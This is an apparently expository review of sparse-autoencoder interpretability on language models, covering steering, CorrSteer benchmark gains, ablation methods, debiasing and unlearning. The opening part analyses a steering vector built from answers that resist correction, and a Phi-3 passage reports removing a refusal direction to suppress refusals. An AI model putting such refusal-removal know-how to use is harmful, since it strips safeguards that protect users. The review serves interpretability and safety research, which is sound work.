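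The cause is the offset $b_i$ in the encoder. Model activations have a large component that hardly varies between texts, and the SAE learns offsets that cancel it. Suppose a feature's reading direction gives −86 on one answer and −80 on the other, and the offset is +86. The feature's value is then 0 on the first answer and 6 on the second. Subtracting the first activation from the second leaves a vector that gives 6 along this direction, but the encoder still adds 86, so the feature's value becomes 92. Scaling the vector up to the usual length of an activation doesn't help, because multiplying 6 by a positive number can't restore the −86 that the subtraction removed.

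The other difficulty is that a steering vector can work by *reducing* a feature, which an SAE cannot represent. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility answer, 51% were stronger on the answers that resist correction. The encoder gives zero for any such feature, as if it were irrelevant. It may also produce a false positive. For example, feature 14004 is strongly active on the resisting answers, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004 (their cosine similarity is −0.82), so the decomposition shows 3517 as active. But 3517 is rarely active on either kind of answer, so a researcher who trusted the decomposition would be wrong to explain corrigibility by it.

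Mayne and colleagues suspect that some steering vectors have no single correct decomposition into features. The same vector may reduce a feature when added to activations that contain it, but increase the opposite feature when added to other activations. The vector's interpretation would then depend on the text the model is processing.

They suggest running the encoder on the activations for each answer separately, then subtracting the results. Every input is then a normal activation, and the differences can be negative. Diffmean makes the same comparison, but they did not test whether this method explains existing steering vectors. Another option is to discard the SAE's encoder and search its directions for the few that best add up to the vector. This avoids the offsets but not the problem of negative components.

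Experiments on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini suggest that both approaches can work. The second approach rebuilt a refusal direction from two SAE features. Both seem related to refusing, and one is especially active on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals better than removing the original did, without lowering the model's MMLU score. Subtracting the average encodings of harmful and harmless prompts led to the same two features. The measurements used only 100 samples and one safety classifier, but agreement between two methods, together with a removal test, is considerably stronger evidence than a list of active features.

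The same approach worked less well for sycophancy. Three features reproduced the vector's effect only weakly in Phi-3, and no small set reproduced it in Google's Gemma models. One of the three seemed to respond to multiple-choice answers in general, which is unsurprising because the vector was built from multiple-choice questions.

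## What have steered features shown about the abilities behind benchmark scores?

CorrSteer is a good test of whether steering reveals capabilities, because the abstract of its first version (August 2025) claimed to have found the ones that "drive performance". Later in that version, Cho and colleagues conceded that their sets of features "lack explicit interpretation of interactions and causality", which makes it hard to maintain that the features drive anything. The version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, dropped the sentence about capabilities from its abstract. Its appendix attributes the improvement to "identifying genuinely task-relevant features", which is a weaker claim. A feature can be relevant to a task without contributing to the ability the task is supposed to measure. For example, a feature that makes the model answer with a letter would help on any multiple-choice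 exam, whatever the subject.

### The gains and the selected features

The table gives percentage scores for the two variants that steer with many features, CorrSteer-A and its pruned version, CorrSteer-P. The Gemma figures are averages over five runs with different training samples, and the Llama figures are single scores.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | CorrSteer-P | CorrSteer-A | Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | CorrSteer-P | CorrSteer-A |
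|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 | 54.70 | 55.48 | 61.41 | 61.73 | 61.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.40 | 30.63 | 30.93 | 32.13 | 35.08 | 34.71 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.46 | 66.00 | 62.06 | 83.97 | 87.10 | 86.83 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 75.38 | 76.48 | 76.53 | 90.07 | 90.33 | 90.30 |
| SimpleQA | 3.78 | 3.80 | 3.74 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Both models gained on ambiguous BBQ, Gemma gained on MMLU, and Llama gained on MMLU-Pro. The other changes were about a point or less. SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering answer options, didn't improve. Cho and colleagues see this as desirable, because it suggests that CorrSteer "modifies behavior rather than injecting content absent from the base model". That reading is sensible, but it narrows the original claim considerably, because it means the features could at most help a model show abilities it already has.

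The labels of the selected features come from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features. Some fit the task and others are baffling:

| Model and benchmark | Layer | Label (shortened) | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMLU | 9 | variations of the word "correct" | 0.14 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 19 | input fields and value assignments in a form | 0.40 |
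| Gemma, MMLU | 10 | light types in 3D programming | 0.17 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 25 | health-related actions and topics | 0.34 |
| Gemma, ambiguous BBQ | 5 | honesty and self-awareness | 0.20 |
| Gemma, ambiguous BBQ | 17 | scientific research and findings | 0.55 |
| Llama, ambiguous BBQ | 15 | neutrality and balance | 0.43 |
| Llama, ambiguous BBQ | 9 | extraterrestrial or paranormal beings | 0.19 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 4 | dumpster rental services and pricing | 0.46 |

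A few apt labels are easy to find in a list of 25 or 31 features, but they aren't always at the top. On ambiguous BBQ, the Gemma feature with the highest correlation is labeled as relating to scientific research. CorrSteer-S, which steers with the top feature alone, gained 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points between runs. A single feature can therefore have a repeatable effect that its label doesn't explain.

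Llama's list for SimpleQA has a different problem. Llama gets only 0.43% of these questions right, so the training sample contains only a handful of right answers. Nine of the 31 selected features have the same correlation, 0.377. If a feature is active in one of $n_+$ right answers and in none of the wrong ones, its correlation is very slightly below $1/\sqrt{n_+}$, which is 0.378 for seven right answers. So each of the nine was probably selected because of a single question. One of them is labeled "references to volcanic activity", and presumably one of the seven questions was about a volcano. Steering with the full set gained four right answers and lost four.

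### How much of the gain is formatting?

Cho and colleagues write that steering Gemma with features for structured output largely stops it from answering MMLU questions with something other than a letter. One can see how much the features do beyond that by fixing the answer format another way and comparing the results.

In one run, CorrSteer-A raised the MMLU score from 52.23% to 56.32%. Constrained decoding without steering raised it to 55.39%, so constrained decoding accounts for 3.16 of the 4.09 points, or 77% of the gain. That run was also better than average for steering. Over all five runs, CorrSteer-A averaged 55.48%, only 0.09 points above constrained decoding, or about 13 of MMLU's 14,000 questions.

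This comparison constrains only the unsteered model's output. If some steered answers were still malformed, constraining them too would raise the steered score a little further. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and more malformed answers, Cho and colleagues constrained both the steered and unsteered models. This cut CorrSteer-A's gain by four-fifths, from 3.56 points with free output to 0.70.

It is uncertain whether even the 0.70 points are real. An earlier version of the paper lists 54 answers gained and 39 lost in a comparison that fits this figure. If steering had no tendency to help, each answer that switched would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The sign test measures how far the counts are from that. With $n_+'$ answers gained and $n_-$ lost,

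$$z = \frac{|n_+' - n_-| - 1}{\sqrt{n_+' + n_-}}$$

For 54 and 39, $z$ is 1.45, and a fair coin would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The average gain over five runs was similar, at 0.53 points, and fairly stable. But every run used the same test questions, so this stability shows only that the choice of training sample matters little, not how the features would do on new questions.

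Llama's MMLU result is equally uncertain. CorrSteer-A gained 299 answers and lost 264, so

$$z = \frac{35 - 1}{\sqrt{563}} \approx 1.43$$

and a fair coin would again do as well about 15% of the time. CorrSteer-P, with 286 gained and 249 lost, comes out at 1.56. A method that found the features behind academic knowledge should have helped the larger model too, unless Llama already had as much of them as it could use. If the method mostly repairs malformed answers, a model that makes few such errors would gain very little.

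Llama's gain on MMLU-Pro is harder to dismiss. CorrSteer-P corrected 103 wrong answers and made 40 right ones wrong, for a $z$ of 5.2. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a million tries. If the Llama runs used constrained decoding, as the Gemma runs in the table did, malformed answers can't explain the gain. The features might have helped Llama use knowledge it already had, or they might have corrected a bias toward some of the ten answer letters. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.

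### Many routes to the same score

Other interventions raise Gemma's MMLU score by nearly the same amount:

| Intervention on Gemma 2 2B | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2 |
| CorrSteer-S (one feature) | 53.0 |
| SPARE (features chosen by mutual information) | 55.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition (no SAE) | 55.1 |
| Single-layer steering plus the SAE's constant | 55.4 |
| Constrained decoding, no steering | 55.4 |
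| CorrSteer-A | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 |

The scores in all but the first two rows are within a point of one another. We would expect this if Gemma has usable knowledge of about 55% of the answers and each method mainly gets it to write them as letters. But the similar scores don't prove this, because fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers as CorrSteer-A did to reach its score, so it must have done more than repair formatting.

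The most informative row is the one for the SAE's constant, the decoder's $b_0$, which belongs to no feature and has no label. When Cho and colleagues added it in a single-layer version of their method, the MMLU score was 55.38%, almost the same as with constrained decoding. They explain that lengthening the residual stream strengthens attention patterns in later layers, which makes the model follow the required format more closely. So a vector with no subject matter can account for most of the gain. Adding the constant is cruder than using CorrSteer-A, however, since it also lowered the score on ambiguous BBQ from 59.1% to 54.0% and the score on MMLU-Pro by half a point.

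Formatting can also explain why the features had high correlations to begin with. A malformed answer is always wrong, so a feature that is active only when Gemma is about to write a letter will predict correctness. Suppose a share $q$ of all answers is malformed and a share $c$ is right. A feature that perfectly separated letters from everything else, and carried no other information, would have the correlation

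$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q\,c}{(1-q)(1-c)}}$$

Constrained decoding recovered 3.16 points. If the letters it forced were right about as often as Gemma's other letters, 55% of the time, then 5.7% of answers were malformed and $r$ is 0.26. If they were guesses, right 25% of the time, then 12.6% were malformed and $r$ is 0.40. The feature about input fields in a form has the highest correlation on Gemma's MMLU list, also 0.40. Even that feature might track only whether a letter is coming, though it could also track how easy the question is.

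The correlations on this list rise from 0.14 in layer 1 to 0.34 in layer 25. Cho and colleagues take such increases to mean that later layers represent more of what the task requires. Later layers are also closer to the output, so their features increasingly reflect the token the model is about to write, which would produce the same trend.

### Features without a formatting label

Cho and colleagues respond to the formatting explanation with an experiment in which they steered with only the selected features whose labels don't concern formatting. The MMLU score was 55.12%, which keeps 89% of the average gain. If formatting explained the whole gain, we might expect most of it to disappear without the formatting features.

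The reply is unconvincing because a label describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. Gemma's feature for health-related topics counts as a non-formatting feature, but its coefficient of 34 is one of the largest on the list, and it is added at the last layer, just before the model chooses a token. Adding it could easily make a letter more likely than an asterisk, whatever the health-related texts have in common. The remaining features also scored 55.12%, slightly below the 55.39% from constrained decoding, so they achieved no more than repairing the format alone would have.

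So the experiment shows that the gain doesn't depend on features with formatting labels, but it doesn't show what the other features do. Counting the malformed answers in that run would help explain their effect. If there were hardly any, the features fixed the format despite their labels. If there were as many as without steering, the 2.9-point gain must have come from better choices between letters.

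There is also a structural reason to doubt that CorrSteer can supply answers. It adds the same vector on every question. At the very end of the network, the model scores each possible next token $k$ by comparing the residual stream $h$ with a fixed vector $w_k$. Leaving aside a final rescaling, adding a steering vector $v$ at that point gives the score

$$s_k' = w_k \cdot h + w_k \cdot v$$

The second term is the same for every question. It can raise all four letters relative to an asterisk, which repairs the format. It can also raise B relative to A on every question, which helps if the model chooses A too often. But it can't favour B where B is right and A where A is right, because only the first term, which comes from the unsteered model, varies from question to question.

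Additions in earlier layers are less restricted, because later layers can respond to them differently on different questions. For example, an early addition might make the model attend more to the options and so use its knowledge better. On Gemma's MMLU list, the coefficients in the first ten layers are all below 5, while four of the last six are above 20. But activations also usually grow with depth, so the coefficients don't show where the effect arises. Running CorrSteer-A with only the early features, and then with only the late ones, would be a simple way to find out.

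### Why the controls are a poor comparison

Cho and colleagues ran two controls on MMLU to show that the choice of features matters. One replaced the selected features with the same number of random ones in each layer. The other computed the correlations after shuffling the record of which answers were correct.

| Condition | Constrained output (%) | Free output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 55.39 | 52.23 |
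| Random features | 28.66 | 6.29 |
| Shuffled labels | 28.63 | 6.24 |

Guessing would score 25%. They conclude that steering produced the improvement only because they had found the right features.

Both controls destroyed most of the model's ability, scoring about 27 points less than unsteered Gemma under the same constraint. The selected features would therefore beat these controls even if steering with them had no effect. A useful control would show whether a harmless edit of similar size helps as much as the selected features do.

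The shuffled run's results are also odd. Cho and colleagues report a highest correlation of 0.038 in layer 1 and no features above the threshold in any other layer, but chance alone should produce a highest correlation of around 0.06 in each layer. The two controls also differ by just 0.03 points, which is surprising if only one layer contributed a feature to the shuffled run, since the other control used random features in every layer.

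When steered with random features, Gemma scored 28.66% if it had to answer with a letter and 6.29% if it didn't. If its letters were equally accurate in both conditions, only about 22% of its answers in the unconstrained condition were letters. Steering can evidently change the output format a great deal, which makes it more plausible that the selected features raise scores partly by making the model answer with a letter more often.

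A fairer control would draw random features from those active on MMLU and scale them so that the total added vector is as long as CorrSteer's. Another would use features that are as active as the selected ones but uncorrelated with correctness. If these controls also reached about 55% with free output, selection would have contributed little. A score near 52% would be good evidence that Cho and colleagues' ranking finds something specific, although that could still be an effect on the format.

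### What carries over from one test to another

Among the question-answering benchmarks in the first table, the largest gains were on ambiguous BBQ, where the right choice is always to say that the text doesn't contain the answer. Cho and colleagues list two Gemma features with labels about choosing as relevant, though they didn't select them for steering. On ambiguous questions, these features have correlations of −0.45 and −0.46 with correctness. The one labeled "decision-making and choice" has a positive correlation of 0.23 on disambiguated questions, where the text does identify the right person.

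So the same feature predicts failure when Gemma should abstain and success when it should choose a person. It seems to track how inclined Gemma is to pick one of the people in the story. Steering against this tendency would raise the score on ambiguous questions even if Gemma read the text no better than before. CorrSteer can also strengthen an unwanted tendency. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, it raised a fairness score for all six demographic categories that Cho and colleagues tested. When they used it to increase bias, the bias score rose in three of the six.

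They also applied the features selected for one benchmark to another, to see whether CorrSteer finds "generalizable circuits". On ambiguous BBQ, the features selected for MMLU did better than those selected for BBQ itself. The MMLU features may belong to a general skill that both tests need, such as weighing each option against the evidence. The first version of the paper instead attributes the transfer to the multiple-choice format that the tests share.

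Knowledge can't be what carried over, because ambiguous BBQ questions don't test knowledge. The feature lists suggest that the tests share something quite general. In Gemma, the feature for "structured data representations" ranks first in layer 20 for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and disambiguated BBQ. In Llama, MMLU and disambiguated BBQ have the same top feature in 9 of 31 layers, all from layer 16 onwards. Each layer has about 32,000 features, so matches by chance would be very unlikely. The nine shared features include ones for timestamps, monetary amounts and author names, none of which has much to do with either test.

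For these benchmarks, the SAE activations come only from the token where the model gives its answer. The shared features might therefore reflect the act of answering with a letter, or how sure the model is of its letter. Confidence would predict success on both tests without causing it. To check whether the features reflect a general skill or the answer format, researchers could remove the options from MMLU questions and have the model write out its answers. Steering should still help if the features belong to knowledge or reasoning, but not if they belong to answering with a letter. Among the existing tests, SimpleQA comes closest to this, and steering did not improve scores there. But both models know so few of its answers that steering had little to bring out.

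The transfer result also casts doubt on ranking features by their correlation with success on a task. If features selected for MMLU steer the model better on BBQ than features selected for BBQ, then the ranking doesn't identify the features that help most with a task, let alone those the model relies on.

### Scoring without malformed answers

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026), which shares no authors with the CorrSteer paper, tested CorrSteer in a setting where malformed answers can't occur. It attached each option to the question in turn, computed the option's probability under the model, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model never had to write an answer. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, CorrSteer left the MMLU score at the baseline of 51.0%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's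 confidence and its accuracy, barely changed, going from 22.12% to 22.01%.

The formatting explanation predicts this result. But the result comes from only one model, and the SAEs and prompts also differ from those in the original experiments, so the failure could have other causes.

Miao and colleagues then looked for individual features that matter for correctness. They trained their own SAEs and selected 300 features, partly by correlation and partly by an estimate of each feature's impact. Removing any one of them barely affected accuracy and changed the calibration error by 0.0125 percentage points on average. Next they ranked the features by the effect of removing them and steered with the top 50 to 300. This brought no improvement either, and steering with the top 128 lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. They conclude that SAE features "capture narrow semantic concepts correlated with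 correctness" but no single one represents correctness itself.

Both experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Removing one feature at a time misses any feature that has a backup, like C in the invented model. The steering formula, apart from a scaling factor for each dimension, is

$$h' = h + \gamma \sum_j w_j\, f_j\, d_j$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. With 128 features, the average weight is 1/128. At a strength $\gamma$ of 1, a typical feature therefore grows by less than 1% of its current activation, and such a small change would rarely alter an answer whatever the feature does. Only a much larger $\gamma$ would make this a serious test.

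Their own method, CORAL, does without SAE features. A small network, called a probe, reads the activations for each option and predicts how far the model's probability $p_j$ is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The program subtracts the average prediction from each one to get $\tilde r_j$, and then corrects the probabilities:

$$p_j' \propto \max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\ 0)$$

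On MMLU, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0%, and two other models of similar size gained 1.0 and 2.9 points. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, DeepSeek went from 55.7% to 73.1%. A probe trained on RACE and one other test also helped on four benchmarks it was not trained on, so it had learned more than the quirks of its training data. Some of the improvement may come from correcting for the scoring method, because the probability a model assigns to a written-out option also depends on the option's length and wording.

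CORAL adjusts the probabilities after the model has finished and changes nothing inside it, although Miao and colleagues call this steering. The gains therefore show that the activations contain information about the right answer that the model doesn't use in its own output. Similarly, a feature could predict correctness, and even help when a researcher amplifies it, because it holds information that the model normally doesn't use.

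That information seems to be spread over many features. Miao and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of DeepSeek's 960 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and no single probe explained more than 8.5% of the variation in the quantity they were predicting. When they reduced the activations to the 100 directions with the most variance, the last few directions still improved the predictions. Yet a linear probe on the full activations did about as well as the deeper network. A linear probe uses only one direction in the activation space, so most of the usable signal must lie along that direction, which presumably combines many SAE features rather than matching any one of them.

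Selecting one feature per layer would then capture only fragments of the signal. Liu and colleagues describe a compromise called SAE-SSV, which selects features with a statistical test and learns from labelled examples how to combine them. To find out whether the model itself uses the combined direction, researchers would still have to remove that direction from the activations and see whether accuracy falls.

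## What happens to a task when the features are removed?

A model relies on a feature only if it would do worse without the feature, so the most direct test is to remove the feature and run the task again. A feature like B in the invented example fails this test because it is inactive until a researcher adds it, so removing it changes nothing.

Removing a feature also tends to keep the model closer to its normal state than amplifying it does, because setting a feature to zero changes it only by the amount it was active. Removal can still do damage, and how much depends on what researchers replace the feature with.

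### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Researchers usually remove a feature by replacing its value with zero, its average over a set of texts, or its value on some other text (resampling, or patching). Two invented features show how much the choice matters. An "exam" feature is 10 on every question of a multiple-choice test. A "plural" feature is 8 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, and half the test sentences have plural subjects.

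| Replacement | Exam feature | Plural feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | falls from 10 to 0 | falls from 8 to 0 on plural sentences, unchanged on singular ones |
| Mean over the test | unchanged | becomes 4 on every sentence |
| Value from a random text in the test | unchanged | becomes wrong on half of the sentences |

Zero ablation sets the exam feature to a value it never has during an exam, so a lower score may only mean that the unusual value disrupted the model. For the plural feature, zero is the normal value when the subject is singular, so ablation replaces correct information with false information instead of just deleting it.

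Mean ablation leaves the exam feature unchanged, so a researcher would conclude that the feature doesn't matter, even if every answer depended on it. Mean ablation sets the plural feature to 4, a value that never occurs naturally, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

Resampling always uses natural values, but it too misses the exam feature. Also, half the random swaps leave the plural feature unchanged, which reduces its measured effect. Swapping only between singular and plural sentences avoids this reduction, and the test then measures whether the model uses the feature to select the verb. To find out whether a model needs the exam feature at all, researchers would have to take the replacement value from texts that aren't exams.

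### Estimating a removal from a slope

Removing every feature of Gemma 2 2B in turn would take more than 400,000 runs per question. *Attribution* is a cheap estimate of the same effect. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to a feature by the change that the ablation would make:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, $f_i$ is the feature's current value and $f_i'$ is its replacement. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every feature, because the backward run computes all the slopes together.

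Suppose a model has read "The teacher" and $m$, the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", is 2.0. A feature for singular nouns has the value 5 here and 0 on "The teachers". If $m$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of the feature, replacing the singular value with the plural one would change $m$ by an estimated 0.3 × (0 − 5) = −1.5. This would lower $m$ from 2.0 to 0.5, and the odds of "is" over "are" from about 7 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

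The estimate fails when the slope changes between the feature's current value and zero. Suppose instead that $m$ rises by 0.8 per unit until the feature reaches 2.5, then stays flat. At a value of 5 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but removing the feature would lower $m$ by 2.0. Feature A in the invented example may behave this way, because removing it hurts performance but increasing it doesn't help.

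*Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. Of the ten slopes at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4.5, five are 0.8 and five are zero. Their average is 0.4, and 0.4 × (0 − 5) gives the correct −2.0. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared both estimates with real ablations in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The single-slope estimate was accurate for most features but too low in some of the earliest parts of the network, where averaging helped considerably.

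### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find the features behind particular behaviours, starting with the choice between singular and plural verbs. They call the result a circuit: a set of features, and the connections between them, that accounts for the behaviour. To test a circuit $C$, they replace everything outside it with average values and measure its *faithfulness*,

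$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged. A circuit that does the whole job by itself scores 1.

Fewer than 100 components were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. When individual neurons replaced SAE features, it took about 1,500 to preserve half. This comparison somewhat favors the features, because the components also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector. The opposite test avoids this problem. Removing only a few components from the intact model eliminated its ability to choose the right verb, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. Achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds.

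Explaining such a circuit to a person is harder. The circuit worked through by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 components and a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the performance. Its features still form a sensible procedure. Some detect the number of the main subject, some detect where the relative clause ends, and some promote a matching verb.

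Their most convincing experiment uses a classifier with a known fault. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%.

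The circuit behind the classifier's answers had 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words changed in probability when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender, and set those to zero. They call this procedure SHIFT.

| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
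|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The four groups in the last column are male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignored gender completely would match it 50% of the time, so the edit removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. General damage would have lowered both accuracies, but accuracy on profession rose by 27 points, so damage can't explain the result. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove.

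SHIFT also tests the labels, which the researchers assigned without using any biographies that separated gender from profession. If the labels had been wrong, removing features by label would probably not have had such a precise effect. The experiment is narrower than a benchmark, though, because it concerns a simple classifier attached to a small model, not text that the model writes. Removing 55 features together also shows that the group matters, but not what each feature does.

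### Features for names the model knows

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied a removal test to a chat model's refusals to answer for lack of information. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature, they measured the difference in how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They scored each feature by its smallest difference across the four categories and chose those with the highest scores, which excludes a feature that responds only to, say, obscure films.

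The "unknown name" feature is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and inactive on LeBron James. Amplifying it made the 2B chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. The steering coefficients were about twice the norm of the residual stream, so this is evidence that the feature can control whether the model answers, rather than evidence that the model normally relies on it.

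For the removal, they edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, so that nothing could be written along the feature's direction $d$ (a row vector of length 1):

$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Refusals fell sharply, so the model normally needs something along this direction to refuse. The edit removes more than one feature, because it deletes everything along $d$ at every layer and token, including what other features contribute. The comparison with random features covers only the steering, so it is unclear how much deleting an arbitrary direction would have reduced refusals.

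The result fits Che and Li's swaps of natural values in Gemma, where removing the information that a name is unknown had a larger effect than adding it. This information seems necessary for Gemma to decline, but it isn't sufficient.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in Gemma, where certain attention heads in later layers copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names, and amplifying the "unknown name" feature reduced their attention even to famous ones. The feature may therefore affect the model's ability to recall facts as well as its tendency to decline, at least when amplified this strongly. The effects on refusal were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

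### Trying to erase knowledge

If a model stores knowledge about a topic in features for that topic, suppressing those features should remove that knowledge. Suppressing features is one approach to *machine unlearning*, which attempts to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The test is whether the model fails on the target topic but keeps its other knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) divides the possible damage into three layers: the target itself, closely related knowledge, and knowledge in distant fields.

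Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, made an early attempt with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. To filter out lucky guesses, they kept only the biology questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. Gemma 2B did so for 172 of 1,273 questions.

One multiple-choice question concerned antibiotic resistance in bats, and a feature for evolution and natural selection was active on it. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer, A, a probability above 0.99. The researchers then clamped the feature to negative values wherever it was active. At around −20, the model instead gave C a probability above 0.99.

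Clamping the feature to −20 is steering rather than removal, because an SAE feature can't be negative in normal operation. At the feature's highest recorded activation, zero ablation subtracts about 11 units of its direction, while clamping to −20 subtracts about 31. The result also doesn't look like forgetting, since a model that had lost the knowledge should guess, and this one was as sure of the wrong answer as it had been of the right one. Farrell and colleagues also note that an edit might destroy information or replace it with something else. They conclude that zero ablation is ineffective in general, although their evidence is this one feature and question. That evidence does show that the model didn't need this feature for this answer, even though the feature's topic fitted the question and steering with it worked.

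Suppressing 10 to 20 features in the newer Gemma 2 2B made the model fail many more of the questions. For a similar loss of hazardous knowledge, suppressing features harmed performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than an existing method that retrains the weights, but it harmed the prediction of ordinary text less. The unrelated questions covered subjects such as history and geography, so they didn't measure damage to harmless biology, where losing a feature for natural selection would presumably do the most harm.

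The researchers also tested whether the features might only detect hazardous questions, while the large negative edit disrupts whatever the model is doing. They kept the chosen features as triggers but applied the edit along random features' directions instead. This caused much less forgetting in Gemma 2 2B, so the direction mattered there. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions caused just as much forgetting.

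Later work has refined the intervention. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the earlier method's weakness to clamping a feature wherever it is active, and makes the clamping depend on the context. *CRISP* (2025) makes the change permanent by training the model to suppress features that are more active on the target texts than on others. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the features only as a detector. When they indicate that an answer concerns the forbidden topic, the program replaces the response with "I don't know." The score on an academic exam stays within 1% of the original, but the method removes nothing from the model and works equally well whether or not the model uses those features.

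### How much do random directions remove?

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, included a random control, which most of these experiments lack. Their model, LLaDA-8B, writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of going from left to right. At each of three layers, they selected the 64 SAE features that were most active on cybersecurity texts relative to general texts. They then trained the model to keep its activations away from those features' directions, while other terms in the training objective protected its general abilities. They repeated the training with 64 random SAE features per layer, and again with 64 random directions from the whole activation space.

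| Directions suppressed | Hazardous cybersecurity questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03 | 64.61 |
| Random directions | 32.36 | 62.19 |
| Random SAE features | 30.23 | 61.69 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.82 | 60.34 |

Guessing would score 25% on the cybersecurity questions, so suppressing the selected features removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge. But suppressing random SAE features produced 79% of the same fall, and suppressing random directions produced 66%. The selected features also lowered the MMLU score the most. For each MMLU point lost, the cybersecurity score fell by 3.8 points with the selected features and by 4.4 with either random SAE features or random directions. This ratio slightly understates how specifically the selected features affect cybersecurity, because a score that is already close to guessing can't fall much further.

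The model was also far from its normal state. When Seo and Kim asked it to write answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, 91 of the answers were empty. Random directions had almost the same effect, with 90 empty answers. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

The effect of selecting features is easier to see when suppression is gentler. In a later run with a new SAE at a single layer, suppressing the selected features lowered the cybersecurity score by 4.8 points and MMLU by 1.4. Random SAE features lowered them by 1.6 and 0.8. Selection clearly helped here, but this was one training run, and the share of valid written answers on a small sample still fell from 92% to 40%. In another comparison, over three runs at low strength, random directions did as well as the selected features.

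One explanation for such poor precision is that an ordinary SAE may have no features specific to the target. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) studied a narrow case in which a model learns facts about many fictional authors and should then forget some of those authors. They measured a feature's selectivity by dividing its average activity on the target author by its average activity on everything else. The best features in a standard SAE scored only about 1.9, so subtracting one removes, on average, about half as much from unrelated text as from text about the target. Suppressing these features made the model worse in general as well as on the chosen authors.

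They trace the problem to the SAE's training objective, which favors reconstructing whatever varies most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the three main directions of the background activity had about 329 times as much variance as the three main directions of the target's activity after the background was removed. At that ratio, reconstructing 1% more of the background reduces the loss more than three times as much as reconstructing all of the target. The SAE can therefore reach a low loss without learning a feature for any particular author.

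Zehavi and colleagues therefore added a training term that groups different phrasings of facts about one author and separates them from other texts. This raised selectivity to 24.5, and the model forgot the chosen authors while losing much less of its other knowledge. The result suggests that narrow knowledge can have a fairly distinct direction in the activations. But the new features are distinct because they were trained to be, so they are no evidence that the features in a published dictionary are equally precise.

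### Why a removal may have no effect

A score that doesn't fall is as hard to interpret as one that does, because later parts of the network may make up for what a researcher has removed, as feature D did for C in the invented model. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper of the same name. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to cause this compensation.

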